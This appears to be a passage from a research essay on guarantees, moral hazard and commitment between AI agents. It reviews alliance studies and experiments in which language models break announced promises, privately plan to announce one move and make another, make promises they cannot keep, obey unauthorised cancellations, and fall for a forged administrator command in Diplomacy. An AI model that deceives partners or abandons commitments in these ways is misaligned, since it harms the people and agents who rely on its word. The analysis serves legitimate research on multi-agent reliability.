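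The model also predicts that only a guarantor well ahead of its competitor can use this strategy. Once China can offer guarantees of its own, the United States makes a firm commitment and accepts some loss of deterrence, because otherwise Taiwan might change sides. The guarantor in Zagare and Kilgour's game also commits firmly when its partner could change sides.

Ambiguity may also give the guarantor less freedom than it expects. The Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* argues that a challenge can change the value of the commitment, so a guarantor that meant to decide later may find that standing aside has become too damaging. The alternative is a clearer promise with more conditions. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* suggests that stronger American assurance would need defined triggers and should come with concrete defence reforms by Taiwan. With such terms,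 the parties again have to decide which events count as triggers.

### Promising less help

A guarantor can limit its aid without conducting an investigation or making its promise vague. It leaves more of the loss with the protected agent, as insurers do with their customers. In the crisis game, this limit also weakens deterrence.

With the same figures as before, an agent that can start a conflict has a reason to do so when its cost of fighting is below the promised aid minus 0.3. Capping aid at 0.3 therefore removes that reason. But deterring the rival whose cost of fighting is 0.4 takes more than 0.633 in aid, so no single amount does both. A cap can do both only if the rival's cost of fighting is at least 0.8.

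Limits do less damage when the stakes are small, because protected parties concede some demands anyway. *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention* (Yuen 2009) shows that a state may make concessions even when it knows a third party will intervene, if the demand is small compared with its own cost of going to war. The same happens in the crisis game. If the rival asks for 0.1 instead of 0.5, an agent with promised aid of 0.65 gives in 55 percent of the time, and one with aid of 0.3 gives in 90 percent of the time.

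This makes guarantees look less dangerous, since a protected party that still has something to lose will not fight over small demands. A patient rival could exploit this restraint by making one small demand after another. The game covers only one crisis, so it can't be used to work out how far that would go, but a low limit on aid would make the tactic easier.

### The record of military alliances

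Governments have used conduct conditions more often than any alternative. Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member. Of these, 139 promised help only if an outsider started the conflict, 74 promised it unconditionally, and 46 created no automatic obligation to fight. The count suggests that treaty writers worry about moral hazard, but it doesn't show that the conditions work.

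Benson, Bentley and Ray tested whether these terms affect who starts disputes. For each year from 1816 to 2000, they looked at pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, and treated each state in a pair as a separate possible initiator. The state started a militarised dispute, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force, in 2,199 of the 188,326 observations. They also separated "revisionist" states, which had publicly called for changing the status quo with the other state, from the rest.

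| Possible initiator | Has an unconditional promise | Observations | Started a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Yes | 159 | 109 (69%) |
| Revisionist | No | 3,067 | 1,505 (49%) |
| Not revisionist | Yes | 10,294 | 21 (0.2%) |
| Not revisionist | No | 174,806 | 564 (0.3%) |

The rows marked "No" include states with conditional promises, states with offensive alliances and states with no alliance. The counts fit the idea that an unconditional promise emboldens a state that already wants something from its rival and has little effect on one that doesn't.

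The article then uses a regression to control for democracy, distance, relative power, shared interests and the length of peace between the two states. The published probabilities for a revisionist state barely differ, at 32.1 percent with no alliance, 32.2 percent with a conditional one and 32.5 percent with an unconditional one. The article nonetheless calls the effect of an unconditional promise dramatic.

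The likely explanation is how the article calculated the probabilities. They match the sum of effects estimated for a typical pair of states, whose chance of a dispute in any year is only 0.3 percent. In this kind of regression, the same coefficient produces a much bigger change when the starting probability is higher. Applying the article's coefficients to a revisionist state that starts at 32 percent gives about 35 percent with a conditional promise and 47 percent with an unconditional one, a substantial difference that agrees better with the raw counts.

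The article is still weak evidence that conduct conditions restrain anyone. It compares the sizes of the effects of conditional and unconditional promises but does not report a statistical test of the difference. Only 159 observations combine a revisionist state with an unconditional promise, and a few long rivalries could account for many of them. The measure of revisionism may also be partly circular, because a state that is about to start a dispute has a reason to announce its demands. Revisionist states with conditional promises were also no less likely to start disputes than those without any alliance, so at best the condition prevented most of the emboldening effect of a promise.

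Other research is more reassuring. *Defense Pacts* (Johnson and Leeds, 2011) examined defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001 and found that states with such agreements were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. Benson, Bentley and Ray object that this average combines treaties that restrain allies with treaties that do not. Studies of entrapment itself have also found few cases, including Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) and Michael Beckley's 2015 study of the United States.

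Part of this disagreement is about definitions. As Benson, Bentley and Ray explain Snyder's definition, entrapment requires the protected state to start a war, so merely bargaining harder does not count. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2024) adds that a guarantor that knowingly accepts the risk is not entrapped either, and may be using its ally's boldness to signal to the rival. Entrapment could therefore be rare even if guarantees often encourage provocation.

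### Do alliances cause conflict, or does expected conflict cause alliances?

In all of these comparisons, states with guarantees differ from those without them before any guarantee takes effect, because states that expect trouble look for allies. This could bias the results in either direction. A government that already plans a confrontation may insist on an unconditional promise, which would make such promises look more dangerous than they are. Guarantors may also refuse unconditional promises to the most reckless governments, which would make the promises look safer than they are.

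Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances*, tried to remove this bias by jointly modelling whether a state has a defensive ally and whether a rival starts a dispute with it. The method needs a variable that affects whether a state has a defensive ally but has no separate effect on disputes. Campbell used infant mortality, on the theory that a government under pressure to spend on public services will seek allies to save on defence. With this correction, defensive alliances neither deterred rivals nor provoked them.

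That result is not conclusive, because infant mortality also tends to be high in poor and badly governed states, which may attract attacks for other reasons, although Campbell controls for income and recent civil war. More importantly for provocation, the analysis measures whether a rival attacks the protected state, so it casts doubt on the evidence for deterrence but does not show whether the protected state itself becomes more aggressive.

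Guarantors can also restrain a protected state during a crisis, whatever the treaty's terms. Campbell describes an argument by Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds (2014) that a guarantor can press the protected state to accept a demand by making clear that it will not fight if the state refuses. Their statistical evidence supports this, and their model predicts that the state will follow the advice when it values the alliance highly. The protected party in Zagare and Kilgour's game was less dependent on its guarantor, and could get firm support because it might leave.

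Even unconditional treaties leave room for doubt. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data covering two centuries and found that states honoured about two thirds of the alliances that a war called into play. In the crisis game, an agent that expected to receive help two times out of three would need a promise of 0.95 before its guarantee deterred the rival. The true reliability of alliances may be higher, because rivals have more reason to attack when they expect the ally to stay out, so wars would test the weakest promises most often.

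### Do these findings apply to software agents?

We can infer almost nothing about AI agents from the size of these effects. States fight over territory and survival, and their leaders answer to armies and voters, so there is no reason to expect a purchasing agent to start disputes 47 percent of the time, as some governments did. The reasoning behind the terms may carry over better, but software changes some of the conditions it depends on.

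Conduct conditions could work better between programs than between governments. If the purchasing agent cancels an order without warning, a log will record it, and a guarantor that reads the log could detect nearly every breach of a rule against such cancellations, easily meeting a standard of one breach in three. That standard is much harder to meet if the condition forbids unreasonable demands, or if the dispute began with a late delivery that appears only in the supplier's records.

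Ambiguity probably carries over less well to AI agents. Governments face few serious crises, so doubt about whether an ally will help can last for decades. The supplier's agent might be able to make hundreds of small threats in a week and soon have a good estimate of how often the reserve agent pays. An ambiguous promise would then work no better than a smaller one. The more optimistic Taiwan model also assumes a dislike of unknown odds, which a language model may not share.

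All three terms can restrain the protected agent only if it takes account of who bears the loss. If it doesn't, the guarantee in the crisis game won't deter the rival either.

Historians can't assign alliances to states at random, but the operator of a thousand purchasing agents could give a guarantee to half of them, chosen at random. The agents with and without guarantees would then differ at the start only by chance, which would remove the selection problem.

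## Can one agent rely on another's promise?

Giving guarantees to half of a thousand purchasing agents would test very little if the agents had no reason to believe them, because a guarantee that nobody believes doesn't change anyone's behaviour. A broken guarantee is worse than none if the protected agent believed it, because that agent has already relied on it and taken the risk.

Suppose the reserve agent in the original purchasing example now belongs to another company. Without cover, the purchasing agent stays quiet and loses 10 on average. If it trusts the promise of 160, it asks for the discount and expects to gain 5. If the reserve agent then never pays, the purchasing agent loses 35 on average, 25 more than it would have lost without the promise.

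The reserve agent has a motive to break its promise. Once the deal has collapsed, paying 160 won't bring it back, and by refusing, the agent risks only its reputation and any enforceable penalty. No experiment seems to have put a language model in exactly this position. In the closest experiments, models announce a move in a game and then choose their real move in private.

### Announcing one move and making another

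In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six standard games from economics. In one, the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers get 0 and the other players get 1, but everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers. In the prompt, the researchers told the model which move it had publicly announced and how many other players had announced each move, then asked what it would actually do. Each game lasted one round, so going back on an announcement had no later consequences.

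On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

That average probably overstates how often these models would let a partner down. The researchers, not the models, chose the announcements, working through every possible combination, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff. Breaking an announcement also sometimes helped everyone. If all the players in the volunteer's dilemma have announced that they won't volunteer, a player that volunteers anyway raises its own payoff from −5 to 0 and everyone else's from −5 to 1.

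Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the broken announcements by who gained. Models broke their announcements 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. A refusal to pay an indemnity is hard to classify this way. The guarantor keeps 160 that it owed the protected agent, but the total stays the same, so a measure based on total payoff would count the refusal as harmless. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often a guarantor would refuse.

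Another model, GPT-5.1, read the tested models' reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models, it usually found little or no sign that they had noticed breaking a promise. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what the models took into account, but it suggests that a guarantor's written reasoning might give no warning of a refusal.

### Binding to one model, cheap talk to another

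In a second experiment, the models wrote their own announcements and played repeatedly with the same partners. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds together. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5. The researchers ran 20 trials of each combination of game and group, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

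Each of the three models broke its announcements much more often in some games than in others. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in one game and 15.3 percent in another. Claude's rates ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent, and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A guarantor's record in one kind of dealing may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

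Agents had privately planned most of the breaches. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 percent of the breaches followed a plan to announce one move and make another. This seems to be the opposite of the one-shot result, though the difference may come from the prompts. In the repeated games, the prompt asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which encourages an agent to consider giving different answers.

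Models sometimes broke fewer announcements with experience. In the diner's dilemma, described below, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and 6 percent in the second, then settled between 12 and 28 percent. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90 percent throughout the same game, and in the volunteer's dilemma its rate rose from 10 percent to more than 30.

The result that matters most for guarantees comes from the mixed groups playing the diner's dilemma, in which five friends split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. Everyone earns 3 if they all order cheap dishes and 2 if they all order expensive ones. But whatever the others order, a diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the difference.

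A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while each GPT agent earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and each Claude agent earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models interpreted the same announcements in incompatible ways. Llama treated an announcement of a cheap order as a commitment and ordered a cheap dish itself. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish whatever the agents had announced.

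The researchers inferred these readings from behaviour, but the payoffs make it unlikely that Llama simply likes cheap dishes, which it ordered in almost every round among other Llamas. The payoffs fit almost exactly a pattern in which GPT-5.2 and Claude always order the expensive dish, while Llama orders the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds among GPT agents and 52 percent among Claude agents. So Llama did change its orders depending on which agents it was with. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, its earnings fell further. If the other agents still always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's share of cheap orders rose to about 47 percent among GPT agents and 55 percent among Claude agents, as one would expect if it was relying on what it heard.

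The gaps were much smaller in four of the other games, at most 0.45. Nobody told the models what an announcement was supposed to mean, and a clear instruction might remove the mismatch. Shi and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 had no payoff gap. In the first round, both models usually announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing expensive ones, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0. They still earned 2 each, when they could have earned 3. The trust scores measured whether announcements were accurate, and an agent can have a perfect record of accuracy without ever promising to help anyone.

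With a guarantee, the rival also has to decide how to interpret the promise. The table uses the earlier crisis game, with promised aid of 0.65 and a rival whose cost of fighting is 0.4. In this example, the guarantor never provides the aid, and the protected agent and the rival each expect the other to interpret the promise as they do.

| Protected agent's reading | Rival's reading | Does the rival threaten? | Chance of a fight | Protected agent's average payoff |
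|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Binding | No | 0% | 1.00 |
| Binding | Cheap talk | Yes | 85% | 0.31 |
| Cheap talk | Binding | No | 0% | 1.00 |
| Cheap talk | Cheap talk | Yes | 20% | 0.52 |

If the rival takes the promise as binding, an empty promise protects as well as a real one, because nobody calls on it. The danger arises when the protected agent trusts the promise but the rival doubts it. The protected agent then gets 0.31, compared with 0.52 if there were no promise. An agent built on Llama might be in this position when facing a rival built on GPT-5.2, if the models interpret guarantees the way they interpret restaurant orders.

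### Broken promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a real alliance. Seven players, each running a European power, negotiate in private and then write their orders in secret. The rules don't enforce their agreements. A player can order a unit to support another player's unit, which strengthens that unit's attack or defence but uses up the supporting unit's turn.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games of Diplomacy. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in the negotiations, and another checked them against the next set of orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

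| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The study classifies promises not to attack as "defense", but a guarantee is more like a promise of support. A player can keep a non-aggression pact by leaving another player alone, whereas a guarantor has to give something up at a time it did not choose. All four models broke between 66 and 76 percent of their promises of support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep easy promises and break the ones that would most limit their freedom. If that were also true of guarantees, protected agents would be least able to rely on the guarantees most valuable to them, because those tend to require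 the most from the guarantor.

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the general-purpose models' orders as invalid, and support orders went wrong particularly often. The method counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it would include cases where a model tried to help but wrote the order incorrectly. The GPT-4o judges also agreed with one another only moderately well in a check on 50 messages, and eight games per model is a small sample.

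Promises may restrain at least one model, but the evidence is weak. When Duffy and colleagues removed the negotiations, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a clear margin, but with negotiations the two were about level. The researchers suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from powers it was friendly with. They did not count o3's broken promises, so their explanation remains a guess.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

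A guarantor can also fail because it never had the means to keep its promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or software can carry out. For example, a chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow may not run again until its user writes to it.

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders or messages to pass on. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and no information about their own limits, failed in 45.9 percent of responses. Most of the failures were promises that the model couldn't keep, and the rest were claims to have done something that it had not done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, failed in only 4.4 percent, mainly because it said what it could not do. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled all the responses, including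 its own, and its labels were too harsh. After correcting for every such error that human annotators found, Tang and colleagues put the smaller models' failure rate at 31.5 percent or more.

These promises were made to human users, but guarantees between agents can fail in the same three ways. The reserve agent may lack access to the account that holds the money. It may not be running when the deal collapses. Or an agent's promise may depend on others it does not control, as when one buying agent says that all the others will stop ordering from the supplier.

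Even with a scheduler, the smaller models failed to make the necessary call to it for 7.6 percent of the relevant promises. Telling the models what they could and couldn't do reduced failures from 45.9 to 25.0 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions worked better, but led models to refuse requests they could have met. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones reduced failures more than the instructions did and caused fewer needless refusals.

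An empty commitment, unlike a lie, can be detected when the promise is made. The purchasing agent can't inspect the reserve agent's future intentions, but its operator could check beforehand whether the reserve agent has the money, permission to spend it and a way of learning that the deal has collapsed.

### Who can cancel a promise?

Agents also drop promises because somebody tells them to. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that serves a whole team in one chat channel. In a typical episode, the assistant promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final. Later, Alice, a colleague, her manager or a bot sends a message cancelling the booking. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, somebody she had named or somebody the operator had authorised could release the assistant from its promise.

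Without a written policy, the larger models let almost anyone cancel a promise. After a colleague told them directly not to make the booking, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 percent. Smaller models made the opposite mistake of carrying out cancelled promises. When Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69 percent of runs, typically acknowledging her message and then booking the room. Some models also failed to carry out promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama 3.1 8B did this with 64 percent of such promises, although one of the six tasks lacked information that the assistant needed.

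Both mistakes would matter for a guarantee. The supplier's agent would benefit from telling the reserve agent that the purchasing agent no longer needs cover, and a guarantor as obedient as the larger models might believe it. A rival could also forge an instruction. In separate trials by Duffy and colleagues, a fake administrator command won over a hostile player in 31 percent of attempts, although all the targets were copies of the small model Mistral-Small.

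An agent could also make the opposite mistake and restart a conflict by acting on a promise after being released from it. Suppose other buying agents have promised to stop ordering from the supplier if the deal collapses. The deal collapses, but the two sides then settle, and the purchasing agent releases the others from their promise. If one of them begins the boycott anyway, it would be retaliating in a dispute that is already over.

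A one-paragraph rule stating who could cancel which promises raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The smaller models kept carrying out cancelled promises until Wei and colleagues also had them keep a written record of each promise and its current status. The record alone largely fixed this problem in most of the models, but they also recorded cancellations from people with no right to cancel and dropped more promises that they still owed. With both the rule and the record, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 83 percent, up from 49 percent with the rule alone.

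### Penalties and contracts

Reputation, the usual substitute for enforcement, seems unreliable here. Llama's gap in the diner's dilemma remained after ten rounds of full information. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding by Emanuel Tewolde and co-authors that repetition sustains less cooperation when partners keep changing, as they might in an open market.

A binding commitment is a promise that its author cannot break, or can break only at a cost fixed in advance. Suppose a court or a payment platform catches a refusal with probability e, then makes the reserve agent pay the 160 and a penalty F. Refusing saves 160 but leads to an expected payment of e·(160 + F), so the reserve agent has no reason to refuse if

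F ≥ 160·(1 − e)/e

A penalty of 40 is enough if the platform catches 80 percent of refusals, but it has to be 160 if the platform catches half. The reserve agent could also deposit the money with a third party in advance, so that it could no longer refuse to pay.

Only one of these studies looked at how language models respond to binding agreements. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about dangerous uses of AI, each built on a simple two-player game. They added a sentence or more describing one of five arrangements, including a binding contract, a contract with penalties and a trusted mediator who gives each side private advice. Nothing enforced the contracts, so the experiment measures how models respond to being told about a contract.

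Without any arrangement, the six models in this part of the study chose the action that was best for both sides together 62 percent of the time. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points and the binding contract by only 3. Contracts with penalties raised it by an amount between those two.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result for both is that neither does. The binding contract raised the share of crashes from 6 to 38 percent, and an exchange of non-binding messages raised it to 26 percent. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often drove straight on after hearing that the other driver would swerve. Since the same model played both drivers, both could reason this way. Real enforcement would presumably have prevented many of these crashes by making at least one driver swerve. But the result shows models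 taking a bigger risk because they believed somebody else's commitment had made it safe, which is what worries people about guarantees.

Contracts work better when something enforces them. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Before the game starts, one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If the others accept, the transfers happen automatically.

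A made-up example shows why this works. Two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, so each does better by not cooperating. Now they sign a contract under which an agent that alone fails to cooperate pays the other 3. An agent that cooperates then earns 3 whatever its partner does, while one that doesn't earns 2 if its partner cooperates and 1 if not, so each does best by cooperating.

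Christoffersen and his co-authors prove more generally that rational play leads to the highest possible total reward if the agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough choice of contracts. They also report better results with contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

The total in the proof includes every agent in the game, which limits how far the proof applies to guarantees. If the rival doesn't sign, the guarantor and the protected agent have reason to maximise their own joint payoff, and some of their gain may come from the rival, as most of the deterrence surplus did in the crisis game. If the supplier's agent could sign too, all three might agree on a fair price and need no guarantee.

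### Programs that read each other

A program can offer its partner an assurance that a government cannot, by showing the instructions it will follow. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move.

Suppose two agents can each send aid to the other. Sending aid lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If both send aid, each gains 2. If neither can make a binding promise, each does better by keeping its aid, whatever the other does, so both keep it and gain nothing.

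Now suppose both agents submit a program that sends aid if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise sends nothing. The two texts match, so both agents send aid and gain 2. An agent that submits any other program receives no aid and ends up with 0 at best. Neither can gain by changing its program, so the promise of mutual aid holds without a court or a second round. An agent can't make this promise and secretly plan to break it, because the plan would have to appear in the text.

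The rule is fragile because one extra space in either program would end the cooperation. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) proposed a more tolerant program. It cooperates with some small probability without looking at its partner, and otherwise simulates how the partner would respond to it and copies that response. The small chance of cooperating unconditionally stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that chance is 5 percent, two of these programs always help each other, while a program that never sends aid gains only 0.15 on average against one of them.

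Program equilibrium is a poor fit for language models because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, and on a prompt that may change between the inspection and the decision. Identical models can also behave differently. When Cobben and colleagues ran the same scenarios five times, a model's individual answers matched its own most common answer in 92 percent of cases. Program equilibrium is a better fit for a short payment program that controls the reserve fund and decides whether to pay without input from the language model. The purchasing agent could read that program in full.

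### The rush to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races Problem*, argued that if agents that care about consequences can bind themselves, they may rush to do so before their rivals, and before they have thought their commitments through. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. But each driver would like to do this first, and if both throw away their wheels at once, they crash.

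Suppose two cautious drivers get 4 each. If only one commits, it gets 6 and the other swerves and gets 2. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, each gets −10. Let m be the chance that both commit this way when both hurry to commit, and suppose that otherwise each is equally likely to be first. If the other driver hurries, a driver expects 4 − 14m from hurrying and 2 from waiting, so hurrying is better when m is below one in seven. Hurrying is also better if the other driver waits, because it brings 6 instead of 4. So when m is below one in seven, both drivers hurry, and each expects less than the 4 it would get if neither did.

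Guarantees could contribute to such a race. Suppose the reserve agent irrevocably backs the purchasing agent's refusal to pay more, while the supplier's parent company irrevocably backs the price rise. Each commitment makes sense if it comes first, but together they make a breakdown certain. Kokotajlo's deeper worry is that taking longer to think puts an agent at a disadvantage, because its rival is more likely to have committed already, and the agent then does best to give in. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit while they still know little, which is when they are most likely to commit to something disastrous.

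One reply is that committing early helps only against agents that give in. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an agent could remove the advantage of committing early. Suppose two agents can split 10 units only if they agree on how, and one commits to taking 6. The other believes 5 is fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. The first agent then gets a little less than 5 on average, however early it committed, and would have done better to ask for 5.

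This works well if both agents have the same idea of what is fair. If each sincerely believes it deserves 6, the second agent thinks the first should get only 4, so it accepts the first agent's demand for 6 a little less than two thirds of the time. More than a third of their deals then fail, even though neither agent is trying to exploit the other. The purchasing agent and the supplier's agent could easily disagree about who should bear a rise in costs.

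Another reply is that commitments can be conditional. A guarantor that can read its rival's program could commit to back the purchasing agent unless the rival has made an incompatible commitment, in which case both would go to an arbitrator. This resembles Tennenholtz's solution and reduces the advantage of committing first. But it works only if both sides adopt compatible conditions, and an agent may still gain by being the first to insist on conditions that suit it.

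A race would also be hard to start in practice, because a commitment influences only those who believe it. Given the rates of broken announcements above, a language model's word alone probably should not frighten anyone into giving way. A race would need the enforceable contracts and readable programs that make guarantees reliable, so these tools could make hasty commitments more dangerous even as they protect against abandonment. No experiment described here tests whether agents would race, and the concern is still theoretical.

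### Binding and moral hazard

Making a guarantee binding can increase provocation, because doubt about the guarantor helps restrain the protected agent. In the purchasing example, the agent asks for the discount only if it thinks the chance of reimbursement is above about 78 percent. If the reserve agent has paid 60 percent of past claims, the purchasing agent doesn't ask, and the two programs together lose 10 on average. If the reserve agent deposits the 160 with a third party, the purchasing agent no longer doubts that it will be reimbursed, so it asks, and the joint loss rises to 35.

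The deposit completely solves the problem of abandonment, but it makes moral hazard worse. The purchasing agent still bears only 40 of the 200 that a collapse costs, and the risk of being abandoned was its last reason for caution.

The result changes if the guarantee includes a conduct condition, so that the third party releases the money only if the purchasing agent did not ask for a discount. Asking then loses the agent 35 on average, the same as without the guarantee, while not asking loses it 2. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and it is certain to receive the 160 if the deal collapses anyway. The joint loss returns to 10, and the purchasing agent bears much less of it than it would without the guarantee.

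A program that pays automatically can check whether the purchasing agent asked for a discount, but not whether the request was reasonable. The parties can forbid all such requests, including reasonable ones, or let a person or another model judge each case. If they use a judge, the purchasing agent has to rely on the judge's promise to decide honestly.

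## Do AI agents act differently when another agent covers for them?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents that are promised protection provoke rivals more often than otherwise identical agents that are not. The evidence therefore comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

Some studies come close to testing this. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), for example, measured risk-taking and blame in pairs of agents that foraged under threat from a predator. But it varied each agent's risk preference, and no agent offered to protect another.

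### Support in a conquest game

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models play a simplified version of the board game Risk. Each of the four players holds territories and has a secret goal of controlling two regions. On its turn, a player can negotiate privately with another player, attack a neighbour, or place up to two armies on another player's territory. The prompt describes this last action as support for the recipient's future attacks. The game does not enforce promises of support.

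In one experiment, researchers told agents to seek more support when negotiating. The agents then obtained 0.56 promises of support per deal, up from 0.29, and their share of wins rose from 22.2 to 30.9 percent over 162 starting positions.

A player can win more often without attacking more often, so the wins are not evidence that the promises made the agents bolder. Support may not explain the wins either. A different prompt, which told agents to deceive when necessary, raised wins to 32.7 percent while barely changing how much support others promised them.

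O'Neill and colleagues logged every attack but do not report whether players attacked more after someone promised them armies. Anyone with the logs could check. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, as it is with military alliances, because a player already planning an attack has a reason to ask for help first.

### Moving another agent up the queue

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an action called GUARANTEE in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents, A, B and C, share one GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours on the GPU cost $30 an hour and the next 24 cost $150 an hour, so at most two of the three jobs can run entirely at the lower rate.

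Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the cheap rate, and earns $500 for finishing that stage. It can then afford the second stage at the cheap rate ($120) but not at the expensive rate ($600).

The agents queue in the order A, B, C, and whoever finishes a stage goes to the back. An agent that has just finished a stage can guarantee one of the others, which moves that agent to the front. The guarantee covers no losses, and the guarantor gives up nothing except any fee, because it was going to the back of the queue anyway. The agent that C or A overtakes loses out.

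Huang and colleagues compared a free guarantee with one that cost $80 per use. The table shows the typical outcome at each price. The row without guarantees and the entries for B follow from the published rules.

| | Cheap hours used | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantees | 18 | Stage 1 | Stage 1 | Stage 1 |
| Guarantee is free | 20 | Both stages | Nothing | Both stages |
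| Guarantee costs $80 | 16 | Both stages | Nothing | Stage 1 |

When guarantees were free, A ran its first stage and then guaranteed C, which moved C ahead of B. C ran its own first stage and guaranteed A in return, so A could finish its job. C could then get ahead of B again only if A guaranteed it a second time. A did so even though it had nothing left to gain, and C finished too. When each guarantee cost $80, A stopped helping once its own job was done.

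Huang and colleagues report that the fee led to fewer "monopolization failures", but they count a failure only if some agents use up all the cheap time and leave another unable to finish. With the fee, A and C left four cheap hours unused. B needed six for its first stage and couldn't afford the expensive rate. So the fee made C worse off without helping B, and the apparent improvement comes from how they define failure.

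The free guarantee also looks less harmful compared with the row without guarantees, where all three agents finish their first stage and none can afford the second. By cooperating, A and C got two jobs done instead of none, although B lost the $500 it would have earned.

In the six trials that the analysis describes, A guaranteed C four times and never guaranteed B, explaining that guaranteeing B would change nothing because B was already next. C guaranteed A in four trials and B in two. In some logs A described C as an ally, while in others it wrote that the move would bring "instability for my competitors at no cost to me". The analysis does not break the trials down by fee, and with only six, one or two different choices could change the pattern.

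The experiment measured how two agents excluded a third, which is different from provocation. It couldn't have detected moral hazard in C, because the game gave C no riskier option once A had backed it. It does suggest that language models will use a guarantee to build a partnership without being told to, and that a small fee can shorten the partnership.

### Generous partners

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "moral hazard" for a finding about language models. Groups of ten players each started with 10 tokens and played for ten rounds. In every round, each player chose what share of its wealth to put into a common pool, which the experimenters tripled and divided equally. The group did best if everyone gave everything, but a player got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it put in, so it always earned more in that round by keeping its tokens.

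Some groups contained one or two bots that gave everything in every round. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 controlled the other players. The researchers ran 108 games, varying the number of bots, whether players could see one another's contributions and whether they knew when the game would end.

Before contributing, each agent predicted what share the others would give on average. This let Hu and colleagues separate an agent's beliefs from its willingness to contribute. Suppose the others give 60 percent on average, and the agent predicts 50 and gives 40. Its belief error is −10 percentage points because it predicted less than the others gave. Its "strategic deviation" is also −10 points because it gave less than it predicted. An agent that gives little because it expects little from others has a strategic deviation near zero, while an agent that expects others to give a lot but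 gives little itself has a large negative deviation.

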